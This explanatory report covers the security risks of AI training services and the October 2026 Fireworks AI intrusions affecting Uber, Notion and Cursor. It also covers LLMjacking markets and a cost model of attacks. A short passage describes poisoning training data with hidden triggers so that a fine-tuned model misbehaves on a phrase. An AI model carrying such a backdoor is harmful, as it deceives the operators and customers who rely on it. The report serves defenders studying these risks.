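# Security risks of AI training pipelines: customer data, cloud access keys and model files

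## How an AI training service works and what it stores

An AI training service is a company that trains, fine-tunes or evaluates AI models for customers on its own machines. Fine-tuning means taking a model already trained on a very large body of text and training it further on a smaller set of examples so that it does one job better, such as answering a shop's customers or writing code in a house style. The work needs clusters of graphics processors (GPUs), which are expensive and difficult to run, so many companies pay somebody else to run them. Fireworks AI, one of the larger services, had more than 10,000 business customers by November 2025, according to Bordeaux's investor profile *Fireworks AI*. Together AI competes with it directly, and Thinking Machines sells a similar service called Tinker. Amazon's cloud arm, AWS, also has fine-tuning products. OpenAI does too, but its *Reinforcement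 fine-tuning* guide now carries a notice that the company is winding down its fine-tuning platform and takes no new users.

A training service must hold three kinds of things for its customers: data, credentials and model artifacts. The data are the examples the model learns from. Credentials are anything that proves identity to a computer system, such as a password, key or token. Model artifacts are the files that training produces or needs. All three are worth stealing. In October 2026, intruders stole secrets and billing records from Fireworks AI and accessed datasets, as Greig reported in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (2026).

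### One job from upload to deployment

Brightmoor Parcels, an invented company, wants a model to answer questions about late deliveries. It has 40,000 old support chats, full of names, addresses and whatever else people typed.

Brightmoor first has to upload its chats to Together AI as a text file with one example per line. Together's software checks the file on the customer's own computer for bad encoding and broken lines, though customers can skip this check for very large files. After the upload, Together's servers check the full structure, including whether each message has a valid speaker. The customer gets back a file ID, and every later job uses that ID to refer to the data. If Brightmoor uploads the same contents again, Together returns the existing file's details instead of making a second copy. Reusing the stored file is convenient, but it means the dataset can stay on the service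 long after the job that needed it.

Next, worker programs parse the file, cut the text into tokens (short pieces of words), and replace each token with a number. Together AI lets customers download this tokenized dataset, so a second copy of the chats now exists in another form. Anyone with the tokenizer, the vocabulary file that maps numbers to text, can turn the numbers back into chats.

Brightmoor then starts the job by sending a request. Together AI's documentation shows that the request requires only a file ID and the name of a base model, but it also has optional fields for two credentials. One is a key to Weights & Biases, a website where engineers watch training curves. The other is a token for Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, which can be entered along with the name of a repository there to receive the finished model. Both credential fields are plain text. A customer who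 fills them in gives the training service credentials for two other companies' systems.

The job waits in a queue, usually for under an hour at Together, and then runs on GPUs. The machines hold the base model, the current batch of tokens and the weights as they change. Weights are the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Often the job leaves the base model's weights alone and trains an adapter, a small set of extra weights that stores the changes from fine-tuning. Adapters are cheap enough that a company can have many. Bordeaux notes that Cresta, a contact-centre firm, runs thousands on one base model at Fireworks.

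During training, the service saves checkpoints, which are copies of the partly trained model. Together allows up to ten per job. Thinking Machines' *Data Model & Permissions* describes two types. A sampler checkpoint contains only the weights, which are enough to query the model. A training checkpoint also contains the optimizer state, the running statistics that the training algorithm uses to set its next step, so anyone who can read it can continue the training. Tinker lets a customer give a colleague or an application a role that can read only sampler checkpoints. But work that nobody has assigned to a project goes into a Default project, where every member of the customer's organisation can read and write checkpoints until an administrator changes the setting.

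Training also involves evaluating the model. In reinforcement fine-tuning, where the model learns from scores rather than example answers, this happens throughout the run. The scorer is often a program that the customer wrote, and it often uses another AI model to judge the output, which requires an access key for that model. Fireworks AI's *Using Secrets* guide told customers to save such keys on their dashboard. The service then passed them to the scoring program as environment variables, which are named settings that a running program can read. Fireworks AI warned customers never to write the keys into code, datasets or reports. This keeps the keys out of shared files, but the scoring program still has to read them unencrypted to use them.

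Scoring moves data as well as keys. In the worked example in OpenAI's guide, the instructions to the judging model contain a fictional company's entire internal security policy. Brightmoor's scorer would likewise send customers' questions and the model's draft replies to the judging model on every call. Customers can keep more of the scoring in their own systems. Fireworks AI described an arrangement in which the customer computes scores in its own environment and writes only the results into the dataset. In AWS's *RFT evaluation*, the customer supplies the scoring code as a Lambda function, a small program that AWS runs on demand.

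When training ends, the result is already stored as a private model in Brightmoor's project at Together. Brightmoor deploys it on an endpoint, an address its website sends questions to, and from then on uses the service every day.

The table lists what is present at each step. The invented service keeps uploaded datasets, checkpoints and logs for the periods that Fireworks AI's *Secure Training* page specified. The seven-day retention period for training curves also comes from Fireworks AI. The entries for the service's own engineers assume an ordinary company where a few people can access production storage.

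| Step | Data | Credentials | Model artifacts | How long they stay | Who and what can read them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upload | 40,000 chats in a text file | Brightmoor's key to the service | None yet | Until Brightmoor deletes the file | Brightmoor's project members; storage and checking programs; storage engineers |
| Parsing | The same chats as token numbers | The service's key to its own storage | Tokenizer | Until someone deletes the tokenized copy | Parsing workers; anyone allowed to download the copy |
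| Training | Batches of tokens in GPU memory; training curves | Weights & Biases key; Hugging Face token | Base model, adapter, optimizer state | Memory: the length of the run. Curves: 7 days, longer at Weights & Biases | The training program; administrators of the machine; for the curves, Brightmoor's Weights & Biases team |
| Checkpoints | None as text, though weights can reveal some training data | The service's key to its own storage | Up to ten unfinished versions | 30 days, less if Brightmoor asks | Project members; programs that resume jobs; storage engineers |
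| Evaluation | Test questions, draft replies, scores | Key to the judging model, in an environment variable | The checkpoint under test | Key: until Brightmoor removes it. Logs: 30 days | The scoring program; the judging model's owner, except for the checkpoint |
| Deployment | Questions from live customers | The website's key to the endpoint | Finished adapter and its configuration | Until Brightmoor deletes the model | Serving programs; engineers; readers of any exported copy |

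GPU memory empties when the run ends, so the stage where the model learns leaves the least data behind. Most of what a thief could find a week later is there for convenience, such as a dataset for the next job, a checkpoint in case of a crash, or a key that nobody has removed. Deletion is not always final. For example, Thinking Machines sells optional backups that let project members restore a deleted checkpoint.

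### Confidentiality and integrity

Customer data, cloud access keys and model files each need both confidentiality (nobody unauthorised reads them) and integrity (nobody unauthorised changes them). People tend to focus on confidentiality for data and keys, and on integrity for models.

The chats pose a confidentiality risk because they contain home addresses. The risk to their integrity is less obvious. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) describes poisoning, in which attackers change the labels on chosen examples, or add examples with a hidden trigger, so that the trained model behaves normally until the trigger appears. An intruder who edited a few hundred of Brightmoor's chats might teach the model to promise a refund to anyone who used a certain phrase.

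A credential must be kept secret because anyone who can read it can usually use it. It must also be protected from tampering, because a job's settings tie each credential to a location and a set of permissions. If an attacker replaces the token and the repository name, the service sends the finished model to the attacker's account. Changing a key's permission from read to write lets anyone who steals the key corrupt the data as well as leak it.

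Anyone who copies the adapter gets what Brightmoor paid for, and might also be able to recover some of the chats from it. Smith and Ingram cite work that recovered recognisable faces from a facial recognition model. Tampering is harder to detect than theft. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, separate symbolic artifacts, such as scripts, whose behaviour an engineer can work out by reading them, from trained artifacts, whose behaviour nobody can infer from inspection alone. The usual check on a file is a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes. A hash can show that a checkpoint is the same file that the service saved last Tuesday, but not that the service made it from the right data by the right procedure, because repeating the training would not produce an identical file.

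### Three ways to give a service the data

Brightmoor uploaded its chats. It could instead have let the service read them from Brightmoor's storage, or trained inside its own cloud account.

Uploading data is simplest for the customer and leaves the most data with the service. Together currently uses this method, and its command-line tool automatically uploads any local file a customer names in a job. Fireworks AI also used it, but after the October intrusions it temporarily switched off self-service upload and download of datasets, as 杨 reported in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (2026). Fireworks AI now lists dataset creation and the whole Managed Training product as retired.

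Leaving the data in place means giving the service access to a storage bucket, a named container for files in the customer's cloud account. Fireworks AI's *Bring Your Own Bucket (BYOB)* guide, written before the retirement, shows exactly what this involved:

- For a bucket at Google, the customer gave access to three Fireworks identities. Two could read the files and one could read the bucket's list of permissions.
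- For a bucket at AWS, the customer created a delegated role, a set of permissions that a named outside party may take on for a time. Fireworks needed permission to list the files and read them, and nothing more.
- As an alternative, the customer could save a fixed AWS key on Fireworks' servers. For Microsoft's Azure cloud the equivalent was a connection string, an access token or the key to a whole storage account.

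Fireworks recommended roles over fixed keys for production and told anyone who used keys to replace them regularly. The difference matters in a break-in because a fixed key works for whoever holds it, while a role provides credentials that expire.

Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service for ready-made models, uses roles in the same way. HKU SPACE's *Security best practices to consider while fine-tuning models in Amazon Bedrock* reproduces a workflow in which the training job runs in accounts that AWS controls and takes on a role to read the customer's bucket.

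The bucket arrangement protects the file at rest. Fireworks promised to keep no copy of the dataset, but its programs read every line of it during training, and it kept checkpoints and logs for 30 days. Read-only access prevents changes to the chats in the bucket, but it does not keep them confidential while the access lasts.

Large customers also make their own arrangements. According to *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026), Uber built a cloud environment for Fireworks to work in, and Cursor, which makes a code editor, gave Fireworks a key to a storage bucket of agent traces. These traces are records of what users and an AI agent wrote and did.

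Training inside the customer's own account keeps data, credentials and model under one owner. AWS's *SageMaker AI Training Jobs* describes a service that comes close to this, although AWS still operates it. The customer chooses the machines, which exist only for the length of the job, and names the role that reads the data, according to AWS's *Setting up training jobs to access datasets*. Stored credentials remain even when a company runs everything itself. AMD's AI Workbench fine-tunes models on a cluster with its own internal storage, yet AMD requires each new project to have a stored secret that gives access to the space for datasets and weights.

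Fireworks' current product falls between these types. With its Training API, the customer's own script reads the dataset, wherever it is, using the customer's own cloud credentials, and sends only batches of tokens to Fireworks' GPUs. Fireworks therefore doesn't hold two of the things an attacker would most want to steal, the key to the customer's bucket and a stored copy of the dataset. It still receives the content, and Fireworks AI acknowledges that "Those tokens are your data". It keeps checkpoints and logs for the same 30 days. Some of the risk also moves to the customer, because in some jobs that train AI agents, the software saves a record of each failed attempt in a temporary folder on the customer's machine. Fireworks AI warns that these files contain raw prompts and replies.

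### Who is responsible for what

The customer decides what to send, which permissions to grant and when to revoke them, which is easy to forget. Fireworks has retired its bucket feature, but the permissions customers granted for it remain active until they remove them.

The training service is responsible for everything on its own machines: the stored keys, its staff's access, and isolation, meaning the barriers that stop one customer's (or tenant's) job from reaching another's on shared machines. Customers have limited means of checking any of this. At Fireworks AI, they could delete their own datasets but had to ask the company to delete checkpoints and logs. They could also encrypt stored datasets and checkpoints with a key held in their own cloud account, and revoke the key to end the company's access. Some arrangements deliberately give the service's staff access. In the Fireworks Lab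 programme, the company's researchers and engineers build the model together with the customer's team.

Whether the customer or the service enforces a protection can vary within a single product. When Fireworks read a bucket at AWS, its token carried the customer's account ID, and the customer's own cloud settings rejected a token issued for anybody else. Google buckets had no such check, so Fireworks itself verified that a bucket belonged with the account that asked for it. This kept one customer from pointing a job at another's data. If Brightmoor had kept its chats at Google, it would have depended on Fireworks' code for a protection that it could have enforced itself at AWS.

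A training service gets its machines, storage and the tools to control them from a cloud provider, often more than one. Fireworks kept uploaded datasets at Google but had development machines at another provider, and the second of the October intrusions came through that provider. The tools vary a good deal between providers. Scott Piper of the security company Wiz compared file storage at six smaller clouds with Amazon's. According to tl;dr sec's summary, only Cloudflare, DigitalOcean and Nebius could limit a key to reading or to a single bucket, and only DigitalOcean and Nebius offered logs of access to the stored data. A training service that keeps datasets at one of the other four cannot use the provider's logs to find out which files an intruder opened.

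## The Fireworks AI intrusions of October 2026

Intruders got into Fireworks AI's systems twice in October 2026. The first time they used the company's internal credentials, and the second time they came through a cloud provider that hosted its development machines. Fireworks attributes the attacks to criminals who wanted to sell access to AI models that other people pay for. The security company Wiz counted at least 13 other platforms for AI developers that reported incidents in the same few weeks, according to Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026).

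Three Fireworks customers have described their losses. Uber lost images of driver's licences, and Notion, which makes software for shared documents, lost chat transcripts. Cursor lost agent traces and then lost control of part of its marketplace for editor add-ons through a chain of stolen credentials.

### The first intrusion and Uber's licences

On 6 October Fireworks found that someone was using its internal credentials to read environment variables from customers' evaluation jobs. These variables can hold customers' keys to other companies' AI models. Fireworks told affected customers between 7 and 9 October and published a bulletin on the 9th, according to ITPro's *Thousands of driver's licenses exposed in Uber data breach*.

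Fireworks has not explained how the intruder got the credentials. TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers* attributes them to an employee, but the bulletin, as quoted by ITPro, calls them "internal Fireworks credentials". They could also have belonged to a service account, which is used by a program rather than a person. Requiring a second proof of identity at login, such as a code from a phone, can protect an employee's account but does little for a service account. In either case, the intruder could use the credentials to read more than one customer's secrets, and narrower permissions would have reduced that access.

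The remedies suggest that Fireworks came to the same view. Cybernews' *Uber data breach exposes thousands of drivers’ licenses* reports that Fireworks replaced credentials and service accounts, removed unnecessary elevated privileges, improved its logging and made it harder to create new credentials without authorisation. The last measure suggests that the intruder may have created some, though Fireworks has not said so.

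The intruder took Uber's data on 7 October, a day after Fireworks had found the activity. Using Fireworks' credentials, the intruder entered the cloud environment that Uber had built for the service and took images of driver's licences and the names, addresses, dates of birth and licence numbers that software had extracted from them. According to Uber's filing with Iowa's Attorney General, which ITPro quotes, Uber's own cloud security team oversaw the environment and alerts were switched on. No alert went off, because the intruder had valid credentials and used data flows that the break-in at Fireworks had opened.

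An alert for failed logins or unknown users will miss this kind of theft, though one for an unusual volume of downloads might have caught it. Cutting the connection on 6 October would have been a more direct control. According to Infobae's *Uber avisó a casi 150.000 conductores que hackers robaron datos* (2026), Fireworks told Uber on 9 October and Uber cut its data connections immediately, but this was two days too late. Uber's investigators established on 13 October what the intruder had done.

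Press reports give very different totals for the number of people affected. Whittaker's *Uber confirms hackers stole thousands of drivers’ license information in data breach*, one of the first reports, listed 2,567 people in Massachusetts, 3,430 in South Carolina and 1,873 in Rhode Island, a total of 7,870. ITPro had notices from more states and counted at least 16,236. Both totals are partial, because many of the notices cover only one state's residents and some give no number. The California Attorney General's public list, for example, gives the dates of the breach (7 October) and of Uber's report (10 November), but not the number of people affected. The best available total is the 149,346 people Uber said it had notified, a figure that Infobae reports from the company's notice to the Oregon Department of Justice. Uber has not said how many of them are drivers. When it wrote to them, it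 had found no misuse of the data, and it offered them free credit monitoring.

### The second intrusion

On 23 October an intruder broke into a cloud provider, which Fireworks has not named, that hosted the company's research and development machines. The next day the intruder used that access to reach the machines and run a program, which Fireworks called "an unauthorized workload" in the bulletin Greig quotes. Fireworks noticed the same day. According to UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, which relays reporting by Bloomberg, the intruder reached tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data.

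Fireworks could not have closed this route only by replacing its own credentials after the first intrusion, because the route ran through another company's systems. But it could have limited what an attacker could reach that way. A common rule is to keep customers' data and keys off development machines, where engineers try things out. Fireworks has not explained why a program on these machines could access customer data. Inc. Russia reports that the company afterwards closed known critical vulnerabilities.

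It is also unclear whether the same people carried out both intrusions. Fireworks attributes the events in general to one financially motivated group, but UNN reports that nobody had yet identified who carried out the second.

### How a read-only key led to a tampered extension

Cursor used Fireworks to train and run models. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, published on 13 November, traces the attack from the first stolen key to the last blocked attempt. It is the most detailed public account of what a break-in at a training service can do to a customer.

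Fireworks exposed the key that Cursor had issued it for a bucket of agent traces, and the attacker used the key to copy data. Cursor ended the access by deactivating the key, so the key was apparently long-lived, meaning it would work until someone revoked it. A delegated role could have stopped the attack at this step, because its credentials expire.

Cursor has since restricted its credentials to certain network locations, where its providers allow that. This should stop a thief who copies a key and uses it from another computer. It probably would not stop one who runs a program on Fireworks' own machines, as the intruder did on 24 October, because the requests would come from an allowed location.

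Most of the traces in the bucket were from 2025. They came from sessions in which the user had not turned on Privacy Mode, so Cursor could use them for training. Cursor says the attacker obtained traces from under 0.05% of users. A small number of the traces contained credentials that Cursor had failed to redact, and under 0.01% of customers had API credentials exposed, the keys that programs use to call other companies' services. Cursor gives no totals, and the first percentage is a share of users while the second is a share of customers, so the number of leaked credentials cannot be calculated from these percentages.

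Redacting the traces before sharing them would have broken the attack chain, and so would deleting them, at least for the older traces. Cursor describes the bucket as storage for historical offline analysis, which suggests that no running product depended on it.

**The business tools.** Starting with the credentials in the traces, the attacker got into some of the online tools that Cursor's staff use. These contained:

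- archived source code that Cursor does not run in its product, some of it with business contact details;
- a limited amount of customer support data and email;
- usage figures, and summaries of some conversations with the coding agent;
- credentials that users had sent to the support team.

Cursor does not explain how credentials from these traces opened its own tools. Some of the traces may have come from its employees, who presumably use the editor too. Regular rotation (replacing a credential and revoking the old one) might have made the credentials useless. Most of the traces were from 2025, and credentials that old should not still have worked in October 2026.

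Users of Cursor's editor can install extensions, or add-on programs, from a marketplace. The marketplace gets them from a public registry called Open VSX and keeps copies in a cache to deliver them quickly. On 29 October the attacker used a credential stolen from Cursor's internal systems to put altered copies of the extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in that cache. Open VSX never carried the altered version.

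Two controls could have worked at this point. The first is to scan stored code and documents for credentials, which might have found the one that opened the cache. Cursor now scans all its code repositories, along with other internal data. The second is to have the editor check each extension against its publisher's signature, so that a changed copy fails to install wherever it comes from. Cursor's list of completed remedies includes checking every other extension and rebuilding the marketplace, but not this signature check.

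**The users' computers.** The altered extension was available from about 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time, or roughly 11 hours, according to Cursor's *Security notice* of the same day. At most 5,000 users requested the affected versions, and the attacker probably gained control of far fewer computers. Mynavi News' *Claude Codeを装う悪意ある拡張機能がCursorで配布、SSHバックドア設置を試みる* (2026) reports that the code ran as soon as the editor loaded it. The code sent the attacker details of the computer, including the names of its environment variables, and tried to set up permanent remote access.

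The remote access failed on most machines because the attacker's code contained errors and the extension usually lacked the administrator rights needed to switch on remote login. The extension still added the attacker's login key and left scripts behind, so uninstalling it was not enough to clean a computer. Cursor published a script for removing them and told affected users to replace every credential the machine could access. Its first notice named only version 2.1.313 of the extension. Cursor had added 2.1.312 by 5 November, when Mynavi News reported on the case, so users of that version who had checked only the version number on the first day might have wrongly thought they were safe.

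The attacker got no further than the marketplace. Cursor releases its editor from a separate code hosting system, which the attacker never entered, and the keys that sign its official updates were not among the stolen credentials. This seems to be the only point in the chain where an existing protection worked. A tampered editor update could have reached many more people than a tampered add-on. Cursor saw the attacker's last activity on 1 November and blocked it.

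Cursor also cut off Fireworks' access to every dataset Cursor had shared with it and stopped running models there. It replaced the exposed credentials, starting with the riskiest, then replaced every other credential in its internal systems as a precaution. It redeployed its production services and temporarily switched off some features, though it had no evidence of a problem with them. It emailed customers whose credentials were in the stolen data a list of the keys to replace, and asked the companies that had issued those keys to revoke them.

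### Why read-only access did not contain the damage

Cursor had given Fireworks permission only to read the bucket, as most security guides would recommend. The restriction worked, and there is no sign that the attacker changed or deleted anything in the bucket. But the attack ended with someone writing malicious code into a marketplace that Fireworks had no permission to access.

Read-only permission prevents a key's holder from changing files, but not from using the information in them. Each credential in the traces had its own permissions, set for a different purpose, and anyone who read the credential could use those permissions in full. Cursor's key therefore gave access to the bucket, everything that the credentials in the bucket could open, and everything that the credentials stored in those places could open. Nobody could have determined the extent of this access from the key's settings.

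The restriction would have helped Uber even less, because the harm was complete as soon as somebody copied the licences. Read-only access is still worth having, because it stops an intruder from poisoning training data at its source.

### What Notion learned and when

Notion used Fireworks to run open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) inside its product. It also used Fireworks to sort users' conversations with its AI assistant into categories for Insights, a feature that shows administrators how their teams use the assistant. The stolen transcripts came from Insights and belonged to fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces, according to Infobae's *Notion confirmó que conversaciones con su asistente de IA quedaron expuestas* (2026). In the great majority of those workspaces, the transcripts had no label showing who wrote them or where. They also left out the results of tools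 the assistant had consulted, but they contained whatever people had typed, including passwords and keys.

Notion's picture of the theft changed several times in a week:

- On the evening of 2 November, Fireworks told Notion that intruders had accessed a small dataset. The first analysis suggested that it was synthetic test data. UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to the Fireworks AI Hack* gives the time of day.
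- On the morning of 3 November, Notion disconnected from Fireworks and deleted everything it had there.
- On 6 November, Fireworks warned that the intruders might have reached real customer data.
- On 8 November, Fireworks confirmed the final list, which included the transcripts.
- On 9 November, Notion began to contact the affected customers.
- On 11 November, Notion revoked the keys to its own service that it had found in the transcripts. It alerted the issuers of other companies' keys the next day, as Thomas, in *Notion AI*, reports.

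The second intrusion probably exposed the transcripts, judging by the timing, though the sources do not say so. If so, Fireworks noticed the intruder on 24 October but took nine days to tell Notion anything and fifteen to tell it what had been taken. A criminal could have had a working key from one of those transcripts for eighteen days before Notion revoked it. Notion had acted quickly on 3 November, but deleting the data could not recover any copy already made.

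Keeping no transcripts would have prevented this loss. Notion believed none were being kept. It maintains that Fireworks had promised by contract not to retain its data, and its notice does not explain why the transcripts were in storage. Fireworks says that its service for running models keeps no data by default and that it found no impact there. Sorting conversations for Insights may have worked differently from answering live questions, with files stored until a batch job ran, though neither company has said so. The contract gives Notion grounds for a complaint, but to know whether Fireworks was complying, Notion would have needed to inspect what was stored or have Fireworks' systems delete each file automatically after use.

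### Fireworks' first statement and its later one

In its bulletin of 9 October, Fireworks described a small incident and said it had found no evidence that anyone had accessed models, datasets, personal information or customers' queries. It published a very different account on 9 November. TechRadar compares the two, and ITPro and Inc. Russia give details of the billing data.

| Kind of data | 9 October | 9 November |
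|---|---|---|
| Stored secrets | Accessed, for evaluation jobs in a limited number of accounts | Accessed |
| Account and billing data | Not yet discovered | Accessed: addresses, invoices, payment history and balances, but no card numbers |
| Datasets | No evidence of access | Accessed in a limited set of accounts |
| Models | No evidence of access | Incomplete models accessed in a limited set of accounts |
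| Queries to running models | No evidence of access | No impact found |

Fireworks says it knew only about the stored secrets when it wrote the first version. That may well be true. Investigations often start with whatever triggered the first alert and widen from there, and a company that waited for certainty would warn its customers too late. But "no evidence of access" is only as reliable as the logs behind it, and Fireworks' later changes included better logging.

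The month between the two versions is harder to defend. By 13 October, Uber had established that someone had used Fireworks' credentials to take its data. Fireworks may not have counted this as access to a dataset, since the files were in Uber's cloud environment, not on Fireworks' own servers. But Infobae was still reporting the original reassurance on 7 November, two weeks after the second intrusion. A customer who relied on it would have seen little reason to revoke a bucket key.

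Fireworks has not disclosed how many customers lost data, whose incomplete models the intruders accessed, or how much of either they copied. Reports also disagree about which intrusion involved the billing data, datasets and incomplete models. ITPro describes them as part of the first, while Inc. Russia places them in the second. Fireworks hired Unit 42, the investigations arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, and has warned that more may come to light.

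No source states which of the two intrusions exposed Cursor's key, and Cursor does not give the date the attacker copied the bucket. Either intrusion is plausible, because the first intruder was reading stored secrets and the second reached machines with access to customer data. If the key leaked in the first, it may have kept working for weeks after Fireworks found the intrusion, and revoking every customer key on 6 October could have prevented everything that followed at Cursor. If it leaked in the second, a development machine could still reach a working customer key more than two weeks after Fireworks learned that intruders were looking for keys.

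## Why attackers choose training services

Two break-ins at Fireworks AI harmed Uber, Notion and Cursor, three customers with little else in common. Each has its own security team, so attacking their shared supplier was probably easier than attacking them one at a time.

A training service can be worth attacking even when none of its customers would be worth attacking separately. This can be true if one break-in reaches many customers, the thief can sell or reuse what is there, and breaking in does not get harder or more expensive as the service adds customers.

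### When an attack pays

On average, an attack makes money when

p × N × v > C

Here p is the chance that the attack succeeds, N is the number of customers it reaches, and v is what the thief can earn from each customer's data and keys. C is the cost of the attack, including the thief's time, tools and risk of arrest. The thief bears this cost whether or not the attack works.

In an invented case, p = 0.1, v = $500 and C = $20,000. One customer is worth an average of 0.1 × $500 = $50 to the thief, so a $20,000 attack on that customer alone would lose money on average. A service with 1,000 such customers is worth $50,000, which leaves an average profit of $30,000. The thief breaks even at 400 customers. Attacking the same 1,000 companies one by one would also bring in $50,000 on average, but it would cost $20 million.

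N is the number of customers whose data or keys the intruder can reach. If internal barriers limited the intruder to 300 of the 1,000 customers, the expected takings would fall to $15,000 and the attack would lose money, even though breaking in would be no harder.

### How many customers one break-in reaches

Braintrust evaluates and monitors AI models for other companies, which store keys with it so that it can call those models. On 4 May 2026 it learned that intruders had got into one of its AWS accounts, which probably gave them access to these keys, according to SecurityWeek's *AI Firm Braintrust Prompts API Key Rotation After Data Breach*. The next day it emailed all its customers, advising them to replace the keys. By then it knew of one affected customer, and three others had reported suspicious jumps in their AI usage.

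Jaime Blasco of the security company Nudge Security told SecurityWeek that the exposed keys probably included those of Box, Cloudflare, Dropbox, Notion and Stripe. He called tools of this kind a "credential warehouse". At Braintrust, the thieves could reach many customers' keys through one account. It is unknown whether they used more than a handful of them.

Benjamin Read and Rami McCarthy of Wiz listed nine platforms for AI developers that had disclosed incidents in October: Fireworks AI, Andromeda, Zeabur, Lightning AI, OpenCode, Railway, Warp, CommandCode and Northflank. *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms* (Read and McCarthy, 2026) added Nvidia's Brev, Trigger.dev and Chainstack in the first days of November. *Agentic Attacks* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) reports that companies had disclosed twenty more related incidents between the original list of nine and 23 November, for a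 total of at least 29. Infobae's count of 13 platforms besides Fireworks would fall between Wiz's two counts.

Only some of these companies train models, but all of them store customers' keys. Northflank, for example, hosts applications and databases, and OpenCode makes a coding agent. In every public account that Read and McCarthy reviewed, the intruders were looking for stored environment variables, especially those that give access to AI models. Northflank told its customers to assume that the intruders had decrypted all of their stored variables, according to Bot Mutiny's *Northflank Tells Customers to Rotate All Secrets After Breach* (2026). Some of those customers had already reported strangers using their AI keys.

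Wiz's count is good evidence that thieves target such platforms, but weaker evidence that they prefer them, because thefts from platforms are more likely to become public. A platform that loses its customers' keys has to tell the customers, while a small company that loses one key may tell nobody. The count also provides little evidence of who was responsible, because Wiz found no single flaw or shared supplier behind the incidents.

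The number of customers attackers could reach can also be mistaken for the number breached. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) describes a compromise at ConnectWise Cloud Backup, a backup service, that "enabled access to more than 2,250 downstream tenants". IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* points out that this figure counts customers whose systems the attackers tried to sign in to, not confirmed breaches.

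### What a stolen key is worth

Most stolen business data is hard to sell, because few buyers want a parcel company's old support chats. A key to an AI model is easier to sell, because anyone who uses AI can use it while the victim pays for it.

The name for this trade, LLMjacking, dates from May 2024, when the security company Sysdig caught thieves using stolen cloud credentials to run AI models. Sysdig estimated that this could cost a victim up to $46,000 a day, according to TechRadar's *LLM services are being hit by hackers*. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) draws on break-ins that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated during 2026. Charges at some victims passed $100,000 in a day, and at others they reached $1 million before the thieves lost access, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills*.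 In several cases, the intruders used stolen keys to switch on AI services that were off in the victim's account. A general key to a customer's cloud account can therefore be worth stealing even if the customer runs no AI there.

Some groups now specialize in breaking in, while others run what Google calls LLM Mixers, services that pool stolen access and resell it by subscription. One of them, Jet Night, charges about $60 a month for unlimited use of what it advertises as the most advanced models. A comparable legitimate plan costs $100 to $250. Google believes Jet Night can make a profit at that price only by using stolen keys.

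Unit 42, the investigators Fireworks hired, describe a similar grey market in China, where resellers known as transfer stations advertise on shopping sites such as Taobao. Many of their users are ordinary developers who want cheap access or live where the AI companies do not sell it. Others want to copy a leading model through distillation, which means collecting its answers in bulk and training their own model on them. OpenCode and CommandCode blamed their October break-ins on attempts at distillation.

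A victim's bill is a poor guide to v, because the thief's gain is probably a small fraction of the damage. One thief supplying Jet Night made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours and left the victim owing nearly $1 million. Jet Night charges $60 a month, so it would have to sell almost 17,000 monthly subscriptions to take in that much. But the argument does not require a large v. The $500 in the invented example is about what eight customers pay Jet Night for a month.

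Prices also suggest that stolen accounts have not yet flooded the market. Far more people bought and sold AI accounts on criminal forums in 2026, and average prices more than doubled, according to ITmedia's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約 知財流出の危険性も高まる「LLMジャッキング」の深刻度*, which summarises a Google report from September. The October break-ins may have changed this since. Company accounts are the valuable ones; Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem* reports that Jamie Collier, an adviser at Google, told journalists in Warsaw that private accounts fetch little on these forums.

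However, a stolen key stops working once its owner revokes it, which is a real weakness in the second premise. Jet Night has announced several outages, probably because victims found the thefts and revoked their keys. A thief who robs a thousand customers at once is especially likely to lose keys this way, because the service will warn all of them together. So v may fall as N rises.

Thieves seem to manage the problem by keeping a stock of stolen keys. In two cases that Read and McCarthy traced to one of the October break-ins, a program made between 14 and 120 calls a day with the stolen keys, apparently to check that they still worked. Somebody then used one of the keys to make about 800,000 calls over thirty hours, and roughly 90% succeeded. Three quarters of the successful calls went to Anthropic's expensive Opus models.

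### Whether the cost stays fixed

Nobody has published what any of these attacks cost, so the evidence for the third premise is indirect. Fireworks, Zeabur and Lightning AI traced their break-ins to stolen credentials. Warp suspected an outside supplier, and OpenCode blamed an old system. Having ten times as many customers would not have made any of these routes harder to use.

A larger theft does take more work, because somebody has to sort through the stolen data, find the keys and test each one. People used to spend a long time on this, but software can now do most of it. Read and McCarthy observed one sweep that tested keys from several organisations within a minute.

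The most serious objection to the whole argument is that a larger service can also pay for better security, which raises C and lowers p.

### The specialist's defence

If Brightmoor Parcels, the invented delivery company with the support chats, ran its own training machines, one or two engineers with plenty of other work would probably have to secure them. A training service can employ full-time security staff. If Brightmoor's own machines would be easier to break into, it would make little sense for the company to avoid the service just because attackers target it.

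Suppose a serious attack succeeds 1% of the time against the service (p = 0.01) and 10% of the time against a customer's own system. Attacking a service with 1,000 customers would then earn the thief $5,000 on average, which no longer covers the $20,000 cost. Good defence has raised the break-even point from 400 customers to 4,000. But Fireworks had more than 10,000 business customers, and an attack on a service with 10,000 customers would still be profitable if each were worth $500 to a thief.

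The customer's risk is the chance of a breach in a year, which also depends on how often thieves attack. If Brightmoor's own system would face one serious attack every two years, its chance of a breach is about 5% a year. The service's chance is 2% if it faces two attacks a year and 18% if it faces twenty. With these numbers, the service is safer than Brightmoor's own system up to about five attacks a year and riskier beyond that, even though each attack on it is a tenth as likely to succeed.

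No source compares the actual breach rates of training services with those of companies that run their own systems. The only evidence is scattered cases, some suggesting that training services are riskier and others that they are safer.

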